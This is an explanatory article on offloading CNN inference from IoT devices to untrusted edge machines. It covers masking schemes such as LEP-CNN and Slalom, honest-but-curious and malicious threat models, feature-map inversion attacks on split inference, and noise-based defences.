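# Privacy-preserving CNN inference offloaded to untrusted edge devices, and the "curious-but-honest" threat model

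## Why small devices hand over CNN layers, and which layers

Privacy-preserving inference offloading lets a small device run a neural network on someone else's computer without showing that computer its data. The device is usually a camera, a drone or a household sensor on the Internet of Things (IoT), a loose name for everyday objects with a processor and a network connection. The neural network is a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type of model behind most image recognition in the 2010s and still the common choice on very small processors. Inference means using a trained model, for example to give a picture a label such as "dog".

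Many of these schemes assume that the other computer is "curious-but-honest", meaning that it carries out every step correctly but its operator tries to learn what they can from the data passing through. The schemes also rely on nearly all of a CNN's arithmetic being in layers with a very simple mathematical form.

### What the layers compute

A CNN is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The input to a convolutional layer has D channels, each an n by n grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. The layer has H kernels, which are small blocks of weights, each k by k and D channels deep. It places a kernel over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds the products to get one output number. Then it moves the kernel along by s places (the stride) and repeats until it has covered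 the whole input. Each kernel produces one output channel, and the H output channels together form a feature map.

The cost follows directly. One output number takes Dk² multiplications and about as many additions, so 2Dk² operations. If the layer first pads the input with a border of p zeros, there are (n − k + 2p)/s + 1 kernel positions along each side, and the whole layer costs

2DHk² × ((n − k + 2p)/s + 1)².

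A fully-connected layer drops the sliding window. Each of its T outputs is a weighted sum of all m inputs, which makes 2mT operations.

Activation and pooling layers come in between. An activation layer applies a fixed function to each number separately. The usual function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A pooling layer shrinks the feature map by replacing each small window with its largest value or its average.

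Convolutional and fully-connected layers are linear. Leaving aside the bias, a constant that some layers add at the end, they satisfy f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any inputs x and r. ReLU does not: with x = 3 and r = −5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 3. (Average pooling is strictly speaking linear too, but it costs so little that offloading schemes leave it on the device with the other cheap layers.)

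### AlexNet, layer by layer

The offloading papers keep returning to AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has five convolutional layers, three fully-connected ones and about 60 million weights. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *LEP-CNN*, the scheme that brought masked offloading to IoT devices, counted its operations for a single image:

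| Layer | Input | Kernels or neurons | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 227 × 227 × 3 | 96 kernels, 11 × 11 | 210,830,400 | 9.3% |
| Convolution 2 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 256 kernels, 5 × 5 | 895,795,200 | 39.5% |
| Convolution 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | 299,040,768 | 13.2% |
| Convolution 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | 448,561,152 | 19.8% |
| Convolution 5 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 256 kernels, 3 × 3 | 299,040,768 | 13.2% |
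| Fully-connected 1 | 9,216 | 4,096 neurons | 75,497,472 | 3.3% |
| Fully-connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 neurons | 33,554,432 | 1.5% |
| Fully-connected 3 | 4,096 | 1,000 neurons | 8,192,000 | 0.4% |
| Total | | | 2,270,512,192 | |

In the first row, the kernels move four places at a time without padding, so there are (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side and 3,025 in all. Each output number takes 2 × 3 × 11² = 726 operations, so the formula gives 726 × 96 × 3,025 = 210,830,400 operations for the layer. Together, the activation and pooling layers add about 1.75 million operations, or 0.08% of the total.

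Other sources give a smaller figure for AlexNet. The 2017 survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives 724 million multiply-and-add steps, or about 1.45 billion operations. The original network divided the channels of convolutions 2, 4 and 5 into two groups, so each kernel covered only half of its layer's input, which halved the computation in those layers. Tian and colleagues count these layers as undivided, which explains the whole difference, but it doesn't affect the argument for offloading.

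Offloading a layer helps when computing its outputs takes much more work than hiding its data. In convolution 4, each output number takes 2 × 384 × 3² = 6,912 operations to compute. The device hides the data by adding a random mask to each number it sends and subtracting a precomputed correction from each number it gets back, which takes one operation per number. This works only for linear layers, so the device has to run the activation layers itself. Those layers take little computation, but the method would not help a CNN that did most of its work in ReLU.

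Operation counts somewhat understate the running time of the non-linear layers, which the device keeps. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that these layers took about 1.5% of the running time of VGG16, a larger CNN than AlexNet, on a single processor thread, compared with 0.08% of operations in AlexNet. Sending data also takes time and drains the battery. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) recommends offloading when a device lacks the memory or speed for the full model, but warns that the energy used by the radio or a poor link can cancel the gain. It advises basing the decision on end-to-end measurements instead of model complexity.

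### The device, its owner and the machine nearby

Tian and colleagues used a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer with one 700 MHz core and 256 MB of memory, which took more than two minutes to run AlexNet on one image. Small devices have since become much more powerful. In *Adaptive AI Task Partitioning and Safe Offloading in Heterogeneous Edge-Cloud Continuum*, Deng, Butkus and colleagues (2026) tested AlexNet and two other CNNs, using a Raspberry Pi with four 2.4 GHz cores and 8 GB of memory as the small device.

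A faster device gains less from offloading a network of AlexNet's size, so the case for offloading is stronger for larger networks and weaker devices. Weak devices are common. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) describes a range from boards that draw 5 to 25 watts, some with dedicated accelerators, down to microcontrollers with less than a megabyte of working memory and a power budget in milliwatts. AlexNet's weights alone take up about 244 MB uncompressed, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017). The masks also need space, and Tian and colleagues kept theirs on a 32 GB memory card. Their method therefore suits a device with a slow processor and a lot of storage, which excludes a bare microcontroller.

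Three parties take part in LEP-CNN. The IoT device, which other papers call the client, holds the private image and receives the result. Its owner prepares the masks in advance on an ordinary laptop and loads them onto the device. The edge device computes the heavy layers. ("Edge" means the edge of the network. Le and colleagues call the small device itself the edge device, but in the offloading literature the term means the helper.) The owner also puts the trained model in cloud storage, and the edge device fetches it when the IoT device comes within range. The edge device therefore has all the weights, but the image, the final result and every layer's input and output in between are secret.

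The argument for using a nearby machine instead of the cloud, meaning a distant data centre, is mostly about delay and reliability, although the cloud has far more capacity. *Where Should Models Run?* (2026) notes that servers at base stations or in local data centres respond sooner than the cloud and can still run larger models than the device could. A remote service also stops working when the connection drops, and Le and colleagues add the recurring cost of streaming video to it. Masking makes distance a bigger problem, because the device has to take the data back after each linear layer to apply the activation function, which means eight exchanges per image for AlexNet.

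Relying on nearby machines raises a trust problem. Users of a cloud service choose their provider, but a drone or a car uses whichever edge machine is in range. Tian and colleagues argue that the common assumption of a trusted edge fails when devices move about or when several parties share the hardware ad hoc. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem in the home, and proposes letting cheap cameras and doorbells borrow idle game consoles, PCs and robot vacuums with graphics chips. The same household may own all of these, but different manufacturers make them, and a camera vendor has reason to worry about handing its customers' video, and its own model, to a competitor's product.

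### Modular arithmetic and the one-time pad

In modular arithmetic, counting restarts at 0 after p − 1, as on a clock face, where p is a whole number called the modulus. Subtraction still reverses addition. Modulo 10, for example, 7 + 8 is 5, and 5 − 8 is 7. Multiplication wraps round in the same way. A linear layer consists of multiplications and additions, so it also works modulo p, and the result agrees with ordinary whole-number arithmetic as long as the true answer fits in the range. Tramèr and Boneh use p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, which is larger than any value that arises in the networks they tested.

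The one-time pad hides a secret number x by adding a random number r, drawn uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and sending x + r modulo p. If p is 10 and an eavesdropper sees 5, the secret could be 7 with r = 8, 2 with r = 3, or any other digit. Exactly one r fits each digit and every r was equally likely, so no amount of computing power can reveal the secret. But the sender must use each r only once. If the same r hides two secrets, subtracting one message from the other removes r and leaves the difference between the secrets. A truly random pad must also be as long as the data, so Tramèr and Boneh use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed into a long stream of masks. Secrecy then depends on the generator's output being unpredictable.

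### The heavier alternatives

With homomorphic encryption, a server can turn an encrypted x into an encrypted f(x) without decrypting anything, and only the client, who has the key, can read the result. Secure multi-party computation protocols let several parties jointly compute a function without revealing their inputs to each other. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use one building block of these protocols, additive secret sharing, in *Efficient Single-Server Private Inference Outsourcing for Convolutional Neural Networks*. It splits a value x into two random-looking numbers that sum to x and gives one to each party, and neither party can learn anything about x from its number alone. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, find that homomorphic encryption requires the most computation, while multi-party computation requires less computation but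 more communication.

To people working on IoT devices around 2018, both looked far too slow. Tian and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a quad-core Raspberry Pi managed four encryptions a second with Paillier, a well-known homomorphic scheme. An AlexNet input has 154,587 numbers, so encrypting a single image would take over ten hours. This estimate is unfavorable to homomorphic encryption because it assumes the numbers are encrypted one by one, while other schemes can pack many into one ciphertext. In their own, more informative test of CryptoNets, which uses a different homomorphic scheme, encryption took only 0.36 seconds, but the first convolutional layer took 626 seconds. CryptoNets also has to use squaring as its activation function because its encryption cannot handle ReLU directly, and such substitutions tend to reduce accuracy.

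Cryptographic methods have become much faster since, so the ten-hour figure does not represent the field today. Zhang and colleagues quote 3.8 seconds for one protected inference on ResNet-32, a smaller and more recent CNN, using a system called Delphi, against a few hundred milliseconds for similar models without protection. That is still a large slowdown for a camera.

### From Slalom to the present

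The combination of masks, modular arithmetic and offloaded linear layers goes back at least to Slalom, in June 2018, which was not designed for the Internet of Things. Its trusted party is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This environment sends the linear layers to a graphics processor in the same machine and checks the results with a quick random test. Tramèr and Boneh put the traffic at over 50 MB for one VGG16 image and thought it would be prohibitive if the two processors were not side by side.

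In January 2019, LEP-CNN separated the trusted party, an IoT device, from the helper, a laptop, and sent about 20 MB per AlexNet image between them over WiFi. Its central identity is the same as Slalom's, although Tian and colleagues do not cite Slalom. *Edge-Assisted CNN Inference Over Encrypted Data for Internet of Things* (2019), the conference version, appeared at SecureComm that year. The journal version, *Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Outsourcing of Deep Neural Network Inference* by Tian, Njilla and colleagues (2021), raised the reported speedup on AlexNet from about 35 times to 40.6.

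All these versions use up fresh masks with every image, so a device eventually runs out. A scheme from 2022 keeps storage constant by building its masks from a fixed pool of random numbers, which makes it somewhat slower. VeriSplit (2024) goes back to one-time masks but keeps the model's ordinary floating-point numbers. It can also hide the weights by dividing the work among several machines, assuming they do not collude. *Efficient and Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Computation for CNN Inference with Untrusted Clouds* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) returns to the cloud with a reusable pool of precomputed masks. It also drops the assumption that the server returns correct results, so the client checks each one before using it.

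## What "curious-but-honest" means

Lu and colleagues drop the "honest" half of the "curious-but-honest" assumption. Most papers call the same model "honest-but-curious", and theorists usually call it "semi-honest". An operator counts as honest if their machine sends back the right answers, even if they store every message for years and sell whatever they can work out from the messages.

### What the edge device sees

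Paverd, Martin and Brown, in *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, apply the assumption to smart electricity meters. Readings taken every 15 or 30 minutes can reveal much about how a household lives. The energy supplier is entitled to receive them. Regulation, audits and concern for its reputation restrain it from attacking the system, but it could still study the data. Paverd and colleagues therefore model the supplier as a legitimate participant that always follows the protocol and cannot eavesdrop on other participants' connections, but tries to learn all it can from the messages addressed to it. For outsiders they keep the much stronger Dolev-Yao model, in which the attacker controls the network and can read or forge any message.

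Anything a curious-but-honest participant computes must come from its view. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, defines the view as the party's own input, the random numbers it drew and the messages it received.

In LEP-CNN, the edge device takes the trained model as input and draws no random numbers. For each image it receives eight masked arrays, one per linear layer of AlexNet. Tian and colleagues give the example of a security camera that needs five images analysed every ten minutes. That comes to 720 images a day, or 5,760 masked arrays, all of which are part of the device's view. A proof about a single image is therefore enough only if the masks for different images are independent.

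An operator can learn some things that are not in the messages. Paverd and colleagues warn that a real implementation may add identifying details, such as a network address, that the protocol description omits and the analysis therefore misses. The security camera has a related problem, because it sends a request only after its motion or sound sensor has gone off. Even if the image is masked, the operator can infer from the request's arrival that something happened near the camera.

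### The simulator

Ideally, "private" would mean that the operator learns nothing about the image. Lindell points out that this is surprisingly hard to define, because an adversary may already know something about it. Someone running a machine next to a car park can guess that the pictures show cars without reading any messages. "Private" therefore has to mean that the messages add nothing to what the operator already knows.

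Cryptographers do this by imagining a program called a simulator. It gets only the information the edge device is allowed to have, which here means the weights, the layer sizes and the number of images, but not the images themselves. From this it must produce a fake view. If no feasible test can tell the fake views from real ones, the real messages gave the operator nothing useful that it couldn't have got by running the simulator.

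For a computation without randomness, such as CNN inference, Lindell's definition has two parts. One is correctness: when everybody follows the protocol, the client gets a wrong output with at most negligible probability. The other is privacy. For the edge device, it requires an efficient simulator S such that, for every image x and every model W,

S(W, n) ≈ view(x, W, n).

Here n is the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break. The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability. It means that for every efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1,

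|Pr[D(S(W, n)) = 1] − Pr[D(view(x, W, n)) = 1]| ≤ μ(n),

where μ is negligible: as n grows, μ(n) eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other such fraction, whatever the power. The image x appears only in the real view, and the simulator has to manage without it.

Randomized computations need a stricter definition. Suppose two parties should each receive an independent random sample of some data, but a faulty protocol gives both the same sample. Each party's view looks fine on its own, but each now knows what the other received. Lindell's general definition rules this out by comparing the view and both parties' outputs together. Lindell refers readers to Oded Goldreich's textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* for further discussion.

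In masked offloading the edge device receives no result, so the simulator is given none either. If the device were supposed to receive the label, the simulator would get it too, and whatever the label reveals about the picture would not count as a leak. With fresh masks, the simulator can fill the eight arrays with random numbers modulo p, which have exactly the same distribution as any layer input masked with a one-time pad. If the camera had sent a feature map unmasked, the simulator could not reproduce it without knowing the picture.

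Tramèr and Boneh use a definition without a simulator, which requires the server's views for any two images to be computationally indistinguishable. In this setting, that is nearly equivalent to a definition with a simulator, because a simulator that knows the weights can run the whole protocol on a blank image. Lindell's simulator for ordinary encryption similarly encrypts a string of zeros.

For LEP-CNN, Tian and colleagues prove a bound on guessing rather than giving a simulation proof. Without the masked value, an adversary guesses a random γ-bit number correctly with probability 1/2^γ, and seeing the masked value raises this probability by at most a negligible ε. The theorem covers a single random number, whereas pixels are far from random and arrive in large batches. This gap is minor because LEP-CNN gives every number its own fresh mask, so a simulation proof would be fairly easy to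 construct.

The argument in Lu and colleagues has a more serious gap. They calculate that the server has a negligible chance of guessing the secret key or the sum of the masks, and conclude that no information leaks, but information can leak even if the server can't guess either one. If a scheme masked only the lower half of each picture, for example, the chance of guessing all the random numbers would also be negligible, yet the server could see the upper half. The scheme by Lu and colleagues is much better than that because it masks everything. However, it draws its masks from a reusable pool, and the odds of guessing a key don't show what someone could learn by comparing many messages.

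### Covert and malicious adversaries

Lindell describes the semi-honest adversary as a very weak model, and some classic problems in cryptography become trivial under it. Two people who distrust each other need a careful protocol to toss a coin over the phone, but if both are semi-honest, one can toss the coin and report the result. Verifying an edge device's answers also becomes trivial, since the answers are right by assumption.

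A protocol proven secure against semi-honest adversaries can also fail to protect against adversaries who deviate from it. Lindell's example is oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver should learn only one of them, without the sender finding out which. The receiver sends two numbers, prepared differently so that it can decrypt the reply to only one of them. A receiver that prepares both numbers the way it should prepare only that one learns both bits, and the sender can't detect it.

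The malicious adversary, at the other end, may do anything, including sending false answers, stopping halfway, or using a different input from the one assigned. Swapping inputs complicates the definition. Semi-honest parties use their real inputs, so the correct output is fixed in advance. With a malicious party, the simulator also has to determine which input the party effectively used. In offloading, the edge device's input is the model, and Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of swap. A cheating worker (their word for the helper machine) might run a smaller network that needs less computation. It might also return wrong results to make a competitor's camera look bad.

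In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a threat model between curious-but-honest and malicious: the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. A protocol secure against covert adversaries must ensure that the honest parties catch any cheating with at least some fixed probability, such as one half. This model fits a company that could lose contracts if caught better than it fits a device that helps a drone once and never deals with it again.

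Tian and colleagues use their own term, "curious-and-dishonest", for an operator who saves effort by skipping the convolutions and returning random numbers of the right size. The device can recompute a small sample of each convolutional layer's output, which detects the cheating with over 99% probability if at least 1% of the numbers are wrong. This threat model is closest to the covert model, though Tian and colleagues don't use that word. It is much weaker than the malicious model, because an operator who changed only a few numbers would have a good chance of avoiding detection.

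Masking withstands a dishonest server better than oblivious transfer does. Tramèr and Boneh prove input privacy against any efficient server, including one that returns garbage. The trusted side covers each message with a fresh mask, so the server sees only random numbers whatever it sends back. The same reasoning seems to carry over to LEP-CNN, although Tian and colleagues don't make the argument. An operator who can watch the camera afterwards could get around this protection by falsifying the last layer and seeing whether the camera raises an alarm. Otherwise, a dishonest edge device mainly threatens the correctness of the answer, and much less the secrecy of the picture.

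Designers start with the weakest adversary mainly, according to Lindell, because the proofs are much easier when it is clear exactly what the adversary will do. A semi-honest protocol is also often the first step towards a stronger one. Even by itself, it guarantees that data won't leak by accident, which can be enough for parties who basically trust each other but don't want copies of their data stored elsewhere. Speed is another reason. In LEP-CNN, turning on the check reduced the speedup on AlexNet from 35.6 times to 30.0.

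### Input privacy, model confidentiality and correct results

Papers often describe a scheme as "secure", which can refer to any of three goals. Input privacy means the helper learns nothing about the picture or anything computed from it. Model confidentiality means the weights stay secret. Integrity, as many papers call the third goal, means the client never accepts a wrong answer. Tramèr and Boneh's definition of integrity requires that, whatever the server does, the client gets either the right result or an error message, except with probability less than some number t.

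Integrity is a stronger requirement than correctness as Lindell defines it. Correctness covers only runs in which every party follows the protocol, so a correct protocol can still give the client no protection against a server that skips some of the computation.

VeriSplit shows how independent the goals are, because the user can switch each one on separately:

- With integrity alone, the camera sends the worker the whole model and the unmasked picture, and later checks some of the results.
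- With input privacy alone, the worker gets the real weights and a masked picture.
- With model confidentiality alone, two workers get disguised weights, and both get the picture unmasked.

Zhang and colleagues give reasons for choosing only some of the protections. Someone who uses their own PC as the worker may not mind exposing the video to it, while the camera's manufacturer still wants to protect its model. If the offloaded layers come from a public model, they don't need to be kept secret, and integrity may be the only concern.

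Model confidentiality also depends on who the model must be hidden from. A camera manufacturer wants to hide its weights from the edge device, while a company that sells predictions wants to hide them from its customers. Masking makes it difficult to hide weights from customers, because precomputing the corrections requires the weights. This is not a problem in LEP-CNN, where the device's owner already has the model. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, the cloud server gives its convolution kernels to the client, so the scheme would not suit a company that wants to keep them secret. Slalom gives the weights to the trusted execution environment (TEE) instead, so the remote user never sees them. Tramèr and Boneh add that the server should first commit to a specific model and then prove that it used that model, because otherwise a customer can't tell whether other customers are getting answers from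 the same one.

### What each scheme assumes

The five main masking schemes differ on all of these points.

| Scheme | Edge device or server | IoT device or client | Model secret from the helper? | Eavesdroppers | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEP-CNN, by Tian and colleagues | Curious-but-honest; optional check against lazy cheating | Fully trusted, never compromised | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; one helper |
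| The 2022 constant-storage scheme | Honest-but-curious | Secure against malware and tampering | No | Can read the traffic but not alter it | Not mentioned; one helper |
| Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh | Malicious | A secure TEE plays the client's part | No | Secure channel between the remote user and the TEE | Does not arise; one server |
| VeriSplit, by Zhang and colleagues | May steal data or weights, or cheat | Trusted implicitly | Optional, with two workers | Not in the threat model | Workers in the same round do not collude |
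| Lu and colleagues | Malicious | Trusted implicitly; receives the kernels | No; the server hosts the model | Encrypted traffic | Not mentioned; one server |

"Malicious" describes what the designers set out to resist, but their proofs don't always show that they succeed, as the key-guessing argument shows. The entries for Slalom also concern a different trusted party from the rest. Tramèr and Boneh treat the TEE as secure and leave the formal modelling of its security to others. They discuss side channels, which are clues such as memory access patterns that other programs on the same machine can observe, but regard most of them as a minor concern for neural networks because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the picture shows.

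LEP-CNN doesn't mention eavesdroppers, but this omission does little harm to privacy. Someone listening to the WiFi link receives the same masked numbers as the edge device, so masks that hide the picture from the device also hide it from the eavesdropper. However, masks don't stop an outsider from changing the numbers in transit, and the camera can't distinguish this from a dishonest edge device. The 2022 scheme deals with this by assuming that standard message integrity codes protect the link. These are short tags, computed with a shared key, that reveal any alteration.

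Non-collusion matters most for VeriSplit's protection of the model, because two workers who compared their disguised weights could recover the real ones. A drone running LEP-CNN may also use several edge devices during a flight, but operators who pooled their records would only have more masked arrays, each with its own fresh mask.

Tian and colleagues assume the IoT device is fully trusted and call its protection a separate research problem. This assumption matters more than the papers suggest, because the device stores the masks. Anyone who copied a camera's memory card before a deployment and then recorded the radio traffic could subtract the masks and see every picture, even if the edge device behaved perfectly. Cameras and drones are also the parts of the system used outdoors, where a stranger can pick them up.

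## What an edge device learns from unmasked feature maps

Masks must be prepared and stored, and the IoT device has to protect them. Split inference doesn't use masks. The device runs the first few layers of the CNN, f₁, on an image x and sends the unmasked feature map v = f₁(x) to another machine, which runs the remaining layers, f₂, to compute f₂(v). This takes one exchange per image, whereas LEP-CNN needs eight for AlexNet.

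He, Zhang and Lee (2020), in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, describe how designers choose the split point. Offloading more layers leaves the device less to compute, but early feature maps can be large and slow to send. They cite measurements from a system called Neurosurgeon, in which a well-chosen split of AlexNet between a mobile device and the cloud took less time and energy than running the whole network on either one.

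Split inference fails the simulator definition of privacy, but that definition doesn't distinguish between leaking a faint outline and leaking the whole picture. Split inference looks safer than sending the picture because a feature map doesn't resemble a photograph, and ReLU and pooling discard detail, so many different images can produce the same map. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that people often assume the image is protected because it never leaves the user's device.

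How well an edge device can recover the input image depends partly on how many values it receives. AlexNet's first convolution turns 154,587 inputs into 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 outputs. Before ReLU, a device that knows the weights has almost twice as many linear equations as unknowns and can solve for the image, unless the kernels largely duplicate one another. After ReLU and pooling, only 27 × 27 × 96 = 69,984 values remain, so the device can usually only approximate the image.

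### Working back to the image

The receiver in He and colleagues' attacks is curious-but-honest and tries to recover x from v. In the "white-box" case it knows f₁. It starts from an arbitrary image x, runs it through f₁, and compares the result with the feature map of the real image x₀. Then it changes the pixels by gradient descent, taking small steps in whichever direction reduces the mismatch. The image it is looking for is

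x* = argminₓ ‖f₁(x) − f₁(x₀)‖² + λ·TV(x).

TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ √(|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|²).

This term favours smooth images over speckled ones, and λ sets its weight. He et al. set λ to 0.1 for splits after the first fully-connected layer and to zero for earlier splits, where they did not need the term.

In the black-box case, the receiver doesn't know f₁ but can submit images xᵢ and see the resulting feature maps f₁(xᵢ). It collects many such pairs and trains a second network g, a decoder, to minimise the average of ‖g(f₁(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖². It can then estimate the input image behind each stolen feature map with a single pass through g.

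A receiver that doesn't know f₁ and can't submit images to it still has f₂, and can collect labelled images of the kind the network classifies. It trains a substitute for f₁ until the substitute and f₂ together label those images correctly, then runs the white-box attack on the substitute.

He and colleagues tested all three on LeNet-5, a small CNN with two convolutional and three fully-connected layers, using the MNIST set of handwritten digits:

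| What the receiver has | Split after the first convolution | Split after the second convolution and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of f₁ | 39.69 dB, SSIM 1.00 | 15.10 dB, SSIM 0.60 |
| Queries to f₁ | 40.72 dB, SSIM 0.99 | 20.81 dB, SSIM 0.80 |
| Neither | 17.86 dB, SSIM 0.64 | 8.03 dB, SSIM 0.38 |

The figures in decibels are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), equal to 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) for pixel values up to 255, where MSE is the mean squared pixel error. At 40 dB a typical pixel is off by about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, and at 8 dB by about 100. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images. He et al. could recognise the digits above roughly 10 dB or an SSIM of 0.3, so the weakest attack at the deeper split is borderline.

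At the deeper split, the decoder did better than the white-box attack, which used the model's weights. This is probably because the decoder was trained on thousands of digits, while the white-box attack, with λ at zero, used no information about what digits look like.

MNIST is an easy target because each image has only 28 by 28 grey pixels. But an edge device in LEP-CNN would be better placed than any of these receivers, because it holds all the weights. It could run the white-box attack and generate unlimited training pairs on its own hardware without querying the camera.

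### Layers, segments and tiles

The leak also depends on how the work is divided. Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference*, presented at the SPACE 2025 conference, studied several weak edge devices that share one CNN. They compared three arrangements:

- Vertical partitioning gives each device a run of consecutive layers, so whole feature maps travel between devices.
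- Horizontal partitioning cuts every layer into segments, so each link carries only part of a feature map.
- Data partitioning cuts the image into tiles and gives each device one tile and a copy of the whole CNN.

The attacker is an outsider who can listen to one link. Mehrafrooz and colleagues assume that such links are often unencrypted because encryption slows down weak processors. In their worst case, the lightweight cipher ASCON raised one device's processing time from 0.122 to 4.432 seconds. The attacker knows nothing about the CNN's structure but can book time on the service like any other customer, submit images and record the data that crosses the link.

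They trained decoders of a few convolutional layers in this way on 40,000 photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Then they fed each reconstruction back into the CNN and counted a success if the CNN gave it the same class as the original. They attacked LeNet-5 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and two larger networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and on Oxford Flowers (8,189 photographs in 102 classes). The CNNs ran on four devices. In the vertical and horizontal arrangements, the attacker received the output of the second layer or of one of two deeper layers, down to the 72nd in MobileNet, and in data partitioning, the attacker received one tile.

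Mehrafrooz and colleagues found that when the attacker had access to the second layer, its reconstructions kept their class most often under vertical partitioning, less often under horizontal partitioning, and by far the least often with tiles. The attack also succeeded less often at deeper layers, with smaller images and with more classes. In a test with MobileNet on two, four and eight devices, adding devices made the attack less successful against tiles and segments but made no difference under vertical partitioning, where the whole feature map crosses the link regardless of the number of devices.

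Tiles leaked least because the attacker had only a quarter of the image and the decoder had to guess the rest. But each tile is an unmasked piece of the original photograph. In the MobileNet tests, a tile was 112 by 112 pixels in full colour, so an attacker could see any face that fell inside it. The attack would still count as a failure if the CNN couldn't classify the reconstructed image. The result therefore supports tiling as a way to limit what one attacker learns about the whole scene, but not as a way to keep the image private.

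Mehrafrooz and colleagues recommend using tiles and as many devices as possible, and running the early layers on a single device so that their outputs never cross a link. Encryption would also stop the eavesdropper they consider, if the devices had the resources for it, but it wouldn't stop a curious edge device, which has to decrypt the data to compute on it.

### Attacks that use image generators

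A decoder trained on squared error tends to output the average of all the images that fit the feature map, which is blurry wherever those images differ. Newer attacks produce sharper images by using generative models, which have learned what photographs look like from large collections of them.

One approach keeps the optimisation but limits which images it searches. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) assumes an honest-but-curious cloud and searches only images that the generator StyleGAN2 can produce, adjusting the generator's input instead of the pixels. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. They report that their attack reconstructs images from deep layers of large vision models much better than earlier attacks.

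In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) present FIA-Flow, an attack that doesn't optimise each image separately or need the weights of f₁. It first translates the feature map into the compressed code that an image autoencoder uses. A network built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 then corrects the code in one step, and the autoencoder turns it into a picture. They trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 pairs of images and feature maps, less than 0.32% of the ImageNet training set.

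To measure the leak, they ran a ResNet-50 classifier on reconstructions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked its answers against the true labels. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right about 0.1% of the time. For feature maps from AlexNet's last convolution, the classifier was right for 28.8% of the reconstructions, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method they tested. For feature maps from ResNet-50, the rate was 71.3% at the end of the first of its four stages, 69.8% halfway through the third and 36.8% at the end of the fourth. The classifier also makes mistakes on original photographs, so even perfect reconstructions would score below 100%. With only 128 training pairs, the rate after the fourth stage was still 27.7%.

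Perera and colleagues extended this to five recent networks and larger images, 512 pixels on each side. Their system uses the feature map to estimate the image and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. It then draws a random sample from the range this gives and refines it, using the feature map at every step. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 79% to 81% of the time, depending on the network.

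Perera and colleagues explain that these pictures contain invented detail. The feature map doesn't determine the whole image, so the generator fills in the rest with something plausible, and a new random sample produces a somewhat different picture. Matching labels show that a receiver can learn what is in a scene. Showing that it could also read a number plate or identify a stranger from deep features would require separate tests. For a home camera, revealing what is in the scene may already be an unacceptable loss of privacy.

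### Adding noise or dropping numbers

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the feature map before sending it. The noise blurs the attacker's reconstruction, but it also makes it harder for the remaining layers to classify the image. In He and colleagues' tests on MNIST, any noise weak enough to keep accuracy above 95% still let the attacker recover recognisable digits, with an SSIM above 0.4.

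Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) got better results in *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?* by also retraining the receiver's layers to tolerate noise. They ran the white-box attack and looked for the weakest noise that still left the reconstructions meaningless to the eye. Averaged over three split points, the relative loss of accuracy was 0.476% for house numbers, 2.066% for traffic signs, and, for two sets of everyday objects, 5.021% (STL-10) and 12.454% (CIFAR-10). They suggest that noise reduces accuracy more when images within a class vary more, which is a problem for a general-purpose camera.

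The name "differential privacy" promises more than these settings deliver. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the output hardly depends on the item. Ryu and colleagues used ε = 200 for the first two datasets and 500 for the others. At 200, the factor e^ε is about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so the inequality rules out practically nothing. The noise is also scaled to a single number in the feature map, so the bound for the whole map is even weaker. The remaining evidence of protection is experimental and covers only one attack, which used no generative model. Protection would be weaker for a camera watching a still scene, because a receiver that keeps every message could average out the noise over similar frames.

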